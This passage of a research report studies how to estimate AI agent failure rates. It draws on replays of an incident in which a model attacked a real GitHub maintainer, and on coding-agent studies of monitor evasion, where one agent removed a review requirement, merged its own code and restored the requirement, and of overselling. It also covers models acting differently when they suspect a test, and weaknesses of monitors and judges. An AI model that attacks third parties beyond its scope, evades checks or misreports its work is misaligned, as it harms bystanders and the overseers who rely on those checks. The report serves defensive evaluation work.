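When an agent's context fills up, the software replaces it with a summary of the work so far, a step called *compaction*, and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues generated such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated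 the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet.

### What the October replays found

Anthropic replayed the incident from a point before the attack began, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The rate fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the comparable rate of starting the attack was between 0% and 13% for three other models.

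In the institute's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, interval 3% to 31%).

The two analyses had different results on whether warnings work, most likely because of timing. Anthropic's successful warning came before the attack had started, while the institute's edits came when the model was about to submit the code, after much of the preparation. Anthropic's late warnings barely worked either. The wording also differed, so timing may not explain all of the gap.

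Anthropic calls this effect *momentum*. It had measured the effect more directly in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers the incidents in Anthropic's own tests. Researchers inserted a reminder of the task's permitted scope shortly before Mythos 5 took a harmful action. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of its own turns, respectively, followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A sign's effect measured at one point in a run may therefore be very different a few turns later.

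In separate samples, Järviniemi and colleagues gave the model the same edited summaries but asked it whether the attack would do harm instead of letting it resume the task. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but its rate of attack in the replays stayed the same. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. A model that acknowledges harm when asked therefore provides only weak evidence that a run is safe.

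Models reasoned spontaneously about harm in 11% to 57% of the continuations in which they attacked, depending on the model. A monitor relying on this reasoning as a warning sign would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks. These percentages alone also don't show whether the reasoning was more common in continuations without an attack.

### The run that stopped by itself

In one of the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. Someone who read only that transcript might conclude that the model stops once it realises its target is real.

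Anthropic replayed the run for up to ten more actions from the point where the model recognized that its target was real, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of continuations. The recognition did matter, because the rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced the company with a fictional one. It rose to 100% when they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Without that statement, recognition usually wasn't enough to make the model stop, so the stop in the recorded run was an unlikely outcome.

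The stopping rate in a longer run could be much higher than 5.5%, depending on how the model's decisions relate to one another. If the model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it will stop within 100 actions in 43% of runs and within 500 actions in 94%. If instead a few continuations develop in a way that leads to stopping and the rest never do, the rate stays near 5.5% however long the run lasts. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. Letting some of the replays run for several hundred actions would help to find out.

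### Three quantities that replay can confuse

The 83% is not Mythos 5's failure rate. It is the probability of one attack given a particular recorded beginning, and investigators chose that beginning because they knew how the run had ended. A fresh run may never reach such a point. Its failure rate is an average over all possible beginnings *h*:

failure rate = sum of P(h) × P(failure given h)

Suppose fresh runs that reach a point like the recorded one fail 83% of the time, and other fresh runs fail 1%. The overall failure rate is 2.6% if 2% of fresh runs reach such a point and 26% if 30% do, but the replays would look identical in both cases.

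| Quantity | What can estimate it |
|---|---|
| Failure given a recorded beginning | Replays from that beginning |
| Failure in a fresh run | New runs of the original task, from the start |
| Frequency of the sign in fresh runs | The same new runs, including those that end well |

The third quantity gives q once the analyst excludes the failures. Counting the sign in replays that ended well does not give q, because those replays all start from the same point in a failed run. By that point, the agent may already have run out of permitted options, or its notes may already describe the target as simulated.

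The institute's original 43 runs with Mythos 5 did start from the beginning, so they provide estimates of the second and third quantities, with the uncertainty described above. More runs under the same conditions would expose real people to the same risk. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened its controls on internet access and now monitors evaluations as they run. New runs of the challenge would therefore test the models in a different set-up.

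Replays can give a fresh estimate of the overall failure rate if their beginnings come from a random sample of all runs. For example, a developer could save the first 100 steps of a random 1% of its runs, replay each of them, and average the failure rates across those beginnings. An archive that keeps only failures can't provide such a sample.

### Many draws from few beginnings

Replay makes it easy to collect thousands of continuations, so the usual formula gives a very small error. This error is correct for the replayed beginning, but it doesn't account for how runs with other beginnings would turn out.

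Suppose a developer replays nine failed runs 100 times each. The average failure rate is 50%, but the rate varies between beginnings with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Treating the 900 continuations as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The correct calculation is

standard error = √(variance between beginnings / number of beginnings + average variance within a beginning / number of draws)

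which gives √(0.09/9 + 0.16/900), or about 10 points. Another 900 draws from the same nine beginnings would hardly reduce it, whereas another nine beginnings would cut it to about 7. Anthropic makes the same point about one of its own experiments, where it judged that extra samples from the same actions would add little precision.

Results can differ greatly between starting points. Anthropic replayed newer models from the decisive moments of three incidents and recorded how often each model did not proceed on its next turn. The percentages are approximate.

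| Recorded run | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 looks perfectly safe when replayed only from the first starting point, but as bad as the model that caused the incident when replayed only from the second. These replays also put each new model in a situation that another model had created. Opus 5 might never have taken the earlier steps, or it might have reached an equally bad situation through different ones. Anthropic accepts that measuring a model's tendency to misbehave requires running it from scratch in a similar environment.

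### Simulated tools and models that notice

Most multi-turn replays need invented tool results. The simulator can copy the recorded results while a continuation follows the original run, but once the model does something new, it has to invent the response of a website or a maintainer. The measured failure rate then depends partly on those invented responses. Replaying a single turn avoids this problem because the model acts before any tool responds, but it only works for failures that one action can reveal.

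Both organisations have also built entirely simulated tests. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 scenarios in which a model attempts a security challenge and can try to attack an unrelated third party. The middle column shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party, and the last column shows how often its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

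| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

These runs are closer to fresh runs than the replays are, because they cover many situations that the researchers did not take from a failed run. But each scenario opens with an invented summary of earlier failed attempts at the challenge, so the rates still depend on how the run begins. The 60% for Mythos 5 is not an estimate for the original challenge.

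Other design choices matter even more. In Anthropic's simulated test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% here. The two tests define failure differently, and Anthropic's test had no solution within the permitted scope. Both sets of figures can be correct, but a developer who used either as f, the overall failure rate, could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

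A model that notices the simulation can bias the results in either direction. If it realises that its targets are not real, it may attack more freely than it would in practice, which makes the estimated rate too high. This is the main problem with the figure for GPT-6 Astra, and it is why the researchers left that model out of their replays. If a model realises that its own conduct is being tested, it may behave better than usual, which makes the rate too low. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement in the newer models is real.

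The reasons for not attacking also affect which runs make good comparisons. When Opus 5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Runs with such obstacles ended without a failure, but they resemble the near-crashes in the driving studies. If they contain the same warning signs as the failures, counting them as ordinary good runs raises q and makes the signs look less useful. Reviewers should at least report them separately.

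### Making failures common and converting back

Some failures are too rare to study with either replays or fresh runs. If a model fails once in 100,000 attempts, 100,000 fresh runs still have a 37% chance of containing no failures. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) sample from a version of the model that fails more often, then calculate the original model's failure rate.

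The method needs two versions of a model, one from before some safety training and one from after. In the main example, the training teaches a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret tokens in the same amount of time whatever the tokens are. The model fails when it uses an ordinary comparison, whose timing can leak information.

*Amplify.* At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers take the change that the safety training made to the logarithms of these probabilities and push it in reverse:

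log p(α) = log p(before training) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

An α of −1 gives the trained model, and an α of 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values extrapolate beyond the earlier model and should make the failure more common.

In the locate step, the researchers look for a value of α at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises roughly linearly. They find it by measuring how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the earlier model, so no one has to label failures. In the main example, this gives α = 4.5.

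*Estimate.* They then draw 1,024 outputs at that setting and label them. In the example 124 fail, or 12.1%. The token probabilities of those 124 outputs also show how quickly each would become more likely if α rose slightly, and the average of these rates is the slope of the line. The estimate for any other setting is

failure rate at α = 12.1% × exp[slope × (α − 4.5)]

With an invented slope of 1.5, the rate is 0.014% for the earlier model and 0.003% for the trained one. If the true slope were 1.65, the trained model's rate would be less than half that estimate.

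The same 1,024 outputs allow a second estimate by *importance sampling*. Each failure gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the amplified one. If the amplified model writes a certain faulty line 10% of the time and the original writes it 0.01% of the time, the weight is 0.001. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the amplified model would contain about 100 copies of the line, so the estimate would be about 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate. The principle is the same as in weighting by recording probability, but these weights are mostly far below 1.

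Extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight over the whole extrapolated range. Importance sampling doesn't require this, but it can count only the kinds of failure that the amplified model produces.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the extrapolated estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. Some of the rates were close to 1 in 100,000, where a direct count can take hundreds of thousands of samples. Importance sampling was often more accurate than extrapolation when failures took a single form, but it could be very inaccurate when they took several. In one coding task, none of the failures in the direct count matched one from the amplified model, and importance sampling gave a rate about 77 times too low. The extrapolated rate for that task was 31% too high, but another extrapolated estimate was five times too high and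 one was eight times too low.

The comparison includes only failures with at least five cases in the direct count, so it cannot show how the method performs on rarer failures. Five cases also provide only a rough benchmark, since the true rate could be less than half or more than double the observed rate.

Like the rare-event methods mentioned at the start, this method could estimate f but not q. The weighted failures could also be used to estimate s, the share of failures that show the sign, if the amplified model fails in the same ways as the original. Without the weights, the share would describe the amplified model instead of the original.

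Applying the method to agents would be a large step. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on short pieces of code from one small model, and it requires the full token probabilities of both model versions, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading commercial models. Long runs also make the weights unstable. If the two versions' probabilities differed by only 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens would differ from 1 by a factor of about 21,000, and an agent's run can be much longer.

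## Coding-agent sessions, imperfect judges and unflagged work

Replays and simulated tests start from situations that researchers chose. Two 2026 studies instead counted problems in sessions where developers used coding agents for their own work. The studies used different rules for what to count, and each rule misses different problems.

### Two counts of the same kind of work

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 sessions for two behaviours. Some sessions came from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. In *monitor evasion*, an agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without the user's permission. In *overselling*, an agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. In one case of evasion, an agent removed a repository's requirement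 for human review, merged its own code, and then restored the requirement.

Claude Opus 5 judged every session against a long rubric. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it.

| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions | Combined |
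|---|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 | 1.1% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 | 1.1% |

The summary's rate of around 2% for each behaviour in 8,600 sessions describes only the SWE-chat part. A single user's sessions contained almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agent could break. Many other sessions had no check to evade, so the rate among sessions with a check would be more informative. Software engineers likewise assess a condition in a program using only the runs that reached it.

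Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 whose quoted evidence supported the claim. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

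Agents most often broke an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of episodes. They misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported their own work in 23% (an episode could have more than one label). In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust, but 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

Problems were much more common here than in Transluce's study. A session had a 52% chance of containing a problem if the previous session in the same repository contained one, and a 34% chance if it did not. These figures imply that about 41% of sessions contained a problem. The difference from the 2% in Transluce's study is mostly due to definitions, since an objection to a misread request counts as a problem here but is far from severe enough to count there.

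### Problems that nobody objected to

When failures are recorded only if a developer objects, false claims that the developer believes are missed. Suppose two agents each falsely report finished work in 100 of 1,000 sessions. Developers catch 60 of the first agent's false claims but only 20 of the second's, because the second agent's claims are more plausible. Counting objections would make the first agent appear to make false claims three times as often as the second, even though their rates are the same.

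Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the missing cases are uneven. Developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule, but they may quietly fix a small coding error themselves. The same limitation affects several of the study's results:

- The rate of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have improved, or developers may have checked their work less closely.
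- Agents working inside a code editor had 0.132 problems per message, compared with 0.051 for agents run from the command line. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks on the command line, so they may also see fewer of the mistakes.
- Of the problems with a visible resolution, 91% were resolved by the agent after the developer objected, and only 3% by the agent on its own. But a mistake that an agent fixed before anyone complained would never have entered the data.

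The second pass rejected 13,778 candidate episodes, about 5,300 of them because the developer had not objected. The 5,300 figure is not an estimate of the number of hidden problems, because some of those episodes were false alarms in which the model had applied its own idea of good conduct, and because the model was already under instructions to skip any episode without an objection.

Both studies include SWE-chat sessions, so someone could check how many of Transluce's roughly 95 severe evasion cases in those sessions drew an objection. That share would be an estimate of how often developers notice this behaviour.

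### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Transluce depends on its judge rather than on developers noticing a problem. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. When a behaviour is rare, nearly all records are non-cases, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If 100 of 10,000 runs show a behaviour, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 80 of those runs and 297 runs that do not show the behaviour.

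Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the standard correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for a language model used as a judge. The flagged records consist of true cases that the judge caught and non-cases that it flagged by mistake:

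flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If this judge flags 5% of runs, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. In 10,000 runs, the judge would flag 208 of 260 true cases and 292 runs without the behaviour.

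The next table shows the corrected rate for the same 5% under other assumptions about the judge.

| | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Specificity 0.96 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Specificity 0.97 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Specificity 0.98 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 3.4% |

Lowering the specificity by one percentage point halves the estimate, while changing the sensitivity by ten points moves it by less than half a percentage point. At a specificity of 95%, false flags alone would explain the whole 5%. Similarly, a specificity of 98.1% could produce Transluce's 1.9% with no true cases. The real specificity is probably higher, since Transluce designed its procedure to avoid false positives and its staff read flagged cases. But the second model reviewed only severe verdicts, so it could not find cases that the judge had missed.

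Developers have to estimate both error rates from records that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 runs, and its error rates come from 100 labelled cases and 300 labelled non-cases. The usual approximation for the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)

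where p is the flagged share, θ the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, and n, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of judged runs, labelled cases and labelled non-cases. The result is 2.6%, give or take 2.5 points. The 300 non-cases account for 94% of the squared error, so having the judge read more runs would hardly help. Estimating specificity to within one point takes about 1,100 labelled non-cases.

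Published corrections often rely on much less data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a specificity of 97% from 91 correct answers out of 94, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from 91% to 99%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the judge is then hardly better than chance.

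When a judge flags nothing, there are no flags from which to estimate a corrected rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this problem with an automated judge of agents that handle customer transactions, and concludes that a near-zero rate from an insensitive judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

### When the judge errs more often in failed runs

If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in failed runs as in other runs, a warning sign looks weaker than it is. If a sign appears in 60% of failures and 1% of other runs, the judge described above would flag it in 49% of failures and 3.8% of other runs, so the ratio s/q would appear to be 13 instead of 60.

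If a judge's error rates differ between good and failed runs, a sign can appear related to failure when it isn't. Failed runs may be longer, which gives the judge more chances to flag something by mistake, and a judge that sees the bad ending may be more likely to flag earlier steps. Suppose a sign appears in 1% of both good and failed runs. The judge's sensitivity is 0.80 in both groups, but its specificity is 0.97 in good runs and 0.90 in failed ones.

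| | Failed runs | Other runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Flagged | 10.7% | 3.8% | 2.8 |
| Corrected with 0.97 for both groups | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Corrected separately | 1% | 1% | 1 |

Using the same specificity for both groups makes the error worse, because the correction removes too few false flags from the failed runs. The bias can also be in the opposite direction if a judge misses more true cases in failed runs, as when a model's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

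Correcting each group separately requires labelled records from both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions this way, and the difference between them fell from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The difference was 7.0 points according to its main rater's labels. With only 48 labelled records per condition, the interval around the corrected difference included zero.

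### Judge errors in ScopeBench

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a test of whether agents respect the limits of a security assignment. Each of the test's 30 tasks has a secret code that an agent can reach only by breaking the stated limits. An agent that submits the code must therefore have broken them, but one that doesn't may have broken them too.

The test included 1,440 runs with stated limits across eight models. Agents submitted the code in 227 of them. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the other 1,213 and flagged 331.

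To check the judge, an expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without knowing which were which. Of the flagged runs, 36 were real violations, and none of the unflagged runs was. Half the sample was flagged, compared with 27% of all the runs the judge had read, so the results had to be weighted to estimate specificity, the share of harmless runs left unflagged. After weighting, about 238 of the 331 flagged runs were real violations and 93 were not. Counting all 882 unflagged runs as harmless, the specificity was 882/(882 + 93), or 90.5%. Without weighting, it would have been 50/64, or 78%.

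The same weighting makes the reported sensitivity of 100% less certain. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with a rate of up to 6%, or about 53 violations among the 882. The sensitivity could then be as low as 238/291, or 82%. The judge flagged all 46 runs in which the secret code appeared in a tool's output but the agent never submitted it. The code's appearance proves a violation independently of the judge, but these violations may be easier to spot than ones where the agent only tried a forbidden address.

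Caldwell and colleagues leave the proven violations alone and correct only the judge's share of the rest:

violation rate = proven share + (1 − proven share) × corrected judge rate

The last column of the table shows the formula's result if the judge's specificity were 65.4%, as it was on an earlier set of 100 runs.

| Model | Proven | Flagged among the rest | Uncorrected rate | Corrected, specificity 90.5% | Corrected, specificity 65.4% |
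|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 49.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

With the 90.5% figure, the formula predicts slightly more false flags for Trinity than the judge raised, so it removes all of that model's unproven violations. With 65.4%, the same would happen to six of the eight models. The higher figure is better because it comes from the runs being measured. On the earlier set, eight of the judge's nine false flags were on runs that human annotators also disagreed about.

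Using one specificity for every model is harder to justify, because a judge may make more errors on some models' runs than on others. The study reports the uncorrected rates as its main result and uses the corrected ones as a check. Neither set of rates shows how often these models would break limits in ordinary work, because none of the tasks has a permitted solution.

### Auditing unflagged work

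The expert's reading of 50 unflagged runs was a small audit. A developer can audit continuously by checking a random sample of what a monitor lets through and recording each item's chance of being checked.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, describe such a system at Pinterest, where a model scores images and text for low quality. Items with high scores go to human reviewers. Items with low scores pass automatically, and reviewers check only some of them. The system stores each audited item's audit probability, which determines its weight. The estimated miss rate is

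miss rate = weighted bad items among those passed / weighted bad items among all reviewed or audited items

Suppose the model sends 6,000 of 10,000 items to reviewers, who find 900 bad ones. It passes the other 4,000, and an audit of a random 5% of these finds 7 bad items among 200. Each represents about 20 bad items among the 4,000, so the model missed about 140 of 1,040 bad items, or 13.5%. Without this weighting, the miss rate would appear to be 7 out of 907, or 0.8%. The 13.5% estimate has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way because it depends on only seven items.

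Pinterest estimated the new model's miss rate at 13.2%, slightly below the previous system's, although the new model passed 42% of items automatically instead of 20%. Gao and colleagues limit extreme weights, which reduces noise but can bias the result. They also retrained a model mainly on its known errors. When set to pass half of all items, it missed 72% of the bad ones, compared with 16% after retraining on a random sample. The known errors came mostly from items that reviewers had seen, so they were not representative of all the traffic.

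Auditors can estimate how many AI agent failures a monitor missed by checking a sample of unflagged transcripts, and they can use the harmless transcripts as comparison runs. They can find more missed failures by sampling transcripts with borderline scores more often, as long as every transcript has some chance of selection. If nobody records the selection probabilities, an analyst has to estimate the sampling weights from a model, which adds another source of error.

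### False alarms from a failure-warning monitor

Some monitors are designed to predict failures. Their alarm is itself a warning sign, and its background rate is the share of successful runs in which it goes off. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained such monitors on records from four agent benchmarks. After each step, the monitor estimates the risk that the run will soon end in failure.

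The researchers set the alarm threshold using successful runs that the monitor had not trained on, which an archive of failures would not contain. They took the highest risk score from each run and set the threshold just above the 90th percentile of these scores. If future successful runs resemble these, about 10% of them should set off an alarm.

The table shows how monitors that predict failure within three steps performed on new runs. The last two columns give results from Bayes' rule, the first using each benchmark's own failure rate and the second using the rate of 1 in 5,000 from the earlier example of a million runs.

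| Benchmark | Successful test runs | Alarm in failed runs (s) | Alarm in successful runs (q) | Risk after an alarm, benchmark | Risk after an alarm, 1 in 5,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 135 | 51% | 7.4% | 96% | 0.14% |
| τ²-Bench | 718 | 99.7% | 12.3% | 80% | 0.16% |
| SkillsBench | 301 | 74% | 9.0% | 96% | 0.16% |
| TerminalBench | 1,122 | 96% | 9.5% | 95% | 0.20% |

In three of the benchmarks, runs that trigger an alarm nearly always go on to fail because about 70% of all runs fail. If only 1 run in 5,000 failed, the same monitors would raise roughly 500 to 700 false alarms for each failure they caught.

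The false-alarm rate can also exceed the 10% target on a new batch of runs. On τ²-Bench, it did so for every version of the monitor. Every task in the test had appeared in training, and Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on new tasks or agents, where q could be quite different.

A false-alarm rate gives q only for the alarm itself. The same study counted specific behaviours in 359 customer-service runs, such as changing an order whose status no longer allowed it. Agents broke at least one of five rules in 19 of 94 failed runs (20%) and 21 of 265 successful ones (8%). These counts fill all four cells of the two-by-two table. Of the runs with a violation, 48% failed, compared with 24% of the others. The true association may be somewhat weaker, because the researchers chose the five rules after reading the failures.

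### How long ordinary records last

An audit has to happen before ordinary records are deleted, and companies often keep flagged conversations longer. Under the consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, it keeps conversations for up to five years if users allow training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. It can keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. A researcher looking back six months would therefore find mostly flagged conversations from users who have not allowed training. Conversations from users who allow training could serve as comparison runs, but these users may use the model differently from those who don't.

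By default, OpenAI has deleted abuse-monitoring logs for business API customers after 30 days. It stores no conversations from customers with a zero-retention agreement, so their runs cannot appear in a sample. Where the terms allow it, a developer can check a random sample for warning signs within the 30 days and keep only the counts. That would preserve an estimate of q, but nobody could later check the same conversations for a new sign.

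Public collections are often more useful for this purpose. SWE-chat includes sessions whether or not anything went wrong, but only from developers who chose to share them. ScopeBench released all 2,160 of its runs, including the 882 with stated limits and no detected violation.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and their providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally applied these duties to most such systems from August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The logs would cover uneventful operation as well as failures, so they could provide comparison runs for any sign they record, such as a blocked command. But the Act does not require full transcripts, and ordinary coding assistants are generally not high-risk under it.

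## Three studies that test reweighting against a known answer

Collider physicists know their weights because they set the prescales themselves, and Pinterest stores the probability of every audit. Many archives have no such numbers. If staff saved transcripts that looked odd, or a script deleted most of the old logs, an analyst has to estimate how likely each remaining record was to be kept. The analyst usually can't check the resulting weights, because the discarded records are gone. Researchers in three 2026 studies could check theirs, because they had the complete data or had simulated it.

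### Estimating a recording probability

The analyst needs a few facts about every run, such as its length, task and date, even if the run was discarded. The simplest method is to group the runs by these facts. If 400 of 1,000 long runs and 90 of 9,000 short runs were kept, the estimated recording probabilities are 40% and 1%, and the weights are 2.5 and 100. With many facts the groups become too small, so analysts usually fit a logistic regression that predicts from these facts whether a run was kept.

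Two conditions have to hold for the weighted rates to be right:

- Every kind of run must have some chance of being kept.
- Among runs that look the same to the regression, those with the warning sign must be as likely to be kept as those without it.

An analyst can partly check the first condition by looking for groups with few or no surviving runs. The second is harder to check, and Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, call assumptions of this kind strong and untestable. They also show that leaving out a variable causes bias only if it is linked both to being kept and to the outcome. For example, the analyst can ignore the time of day if staff save more runs at night but the sign is equally common at all hours.

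### Scoring only the correct answers

Some researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. They change one step of a problem and check whether the answer changes to match. Several published analyses of reasoning include only problems the model first answered correctly, so a correct answer acts as the trigger. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this selection changes the result.

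The study used editable arithmetic problems with 1 to 11 operations. For each problem, a program replaced one intermediate value and worked out the new answer. The model solved the original and edited versions in separate prompts, and passed if it got the edited version right. This may measure arithmetic skill as much as faithfulness, but it still works as a test of weighting because the result is available for every problem.

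The main model, GLM-5.3, answered 515 of 1,000 original problems correctly and passed on 299 of those (58.1%), compared with 507 of all 1,000 (50.7%). On smaller samples, the gap between these two rates was 1.6 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 2.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 6.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of these three gaps, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was statistically significant.

Pan and Pan give an exact formula for the gap, which applies to any archive:

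gap = covariance between passing and being kept / share of records kept

For GLM-5.3 this is (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515)/0.515, or 7.4 points.

They then tried to recover the 50.7% from the 515 correct answers alone, using the number of operations to estimate each problem's chance of a correct answer. A logistic regression gave 56.4%, and a separate probability for each number of operations gave 55.5%. The two versions removed only 23% and 34% of the gap. The reason is visible in the published counts:

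| Editable operations | Problems | Answered correctly | Passed, if correct | Passed, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 74% | 77% |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 41% | 34% |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 50% | 35% |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 40% | 26% |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 50% | 37% |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 61% | 53% |

Weighting corrects for the third column. A correct answer counts 1.3 times if the problem has one operation and 3.3 times if it has 11, so longer problems get their proper share. But the method uses correct answers to represent wrong ones with the same number of operations, and in six of the seven groups the model passed more often on problems it had answered correctly than on those it had answered wrongly, so the second condition fails. Something other than the number of operations affects both results, and Pan and Pan could not identify it.

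The regression did worse than the separate probabilities because it assumes the log-odds fall in a straight line. It predicted 68% correct answers for one operation, but the true share was 75%.

### Documents that an agent never opened

A research agent searches for documents, reads some of them and writes a report. What it finds early affects what it looks for next, so the documents it opens are a selective sample. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, tried to estimate what the full pool of available documents would have shown. Each document had a score between −1 and +1 for which side of a question it supported, and the true answer was the pool's average score. The search software picked documents at random with unequal probabilities and logged those probabilities, so the weights were known.

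Their method is a *doubly robust estimator*, which combines weights with predictions:

1. Before the search, predict the score of every document from features such as its text, and average the predictions.
2. For each document the agent opens, subtract the predicted score from the actual one.
3. Divide this error by the number of documents in the pool times the probability of choosing that document. If the agent can stop early, also divide by the probability of getting that far.
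4. Average these corrections over the planned number of searches and add the result to the average prediction.

Suppose the pool has 10 documents with an average predicted score of 0.2, and the agent always opens two. The first had a 40% chance of selection and scores 0.9 instead of the predicted 0.5, so its correction is 0.4/(10 × 0.4) = 0.1. The second had a 5% chance and scores −0.1 instead of the predicted 0, so its correction is −0.1/(10 × 0.05) = −0.2. The average correction is −0.05, so the estimate is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Averaging the scores of the two opened documents would give 0.4.

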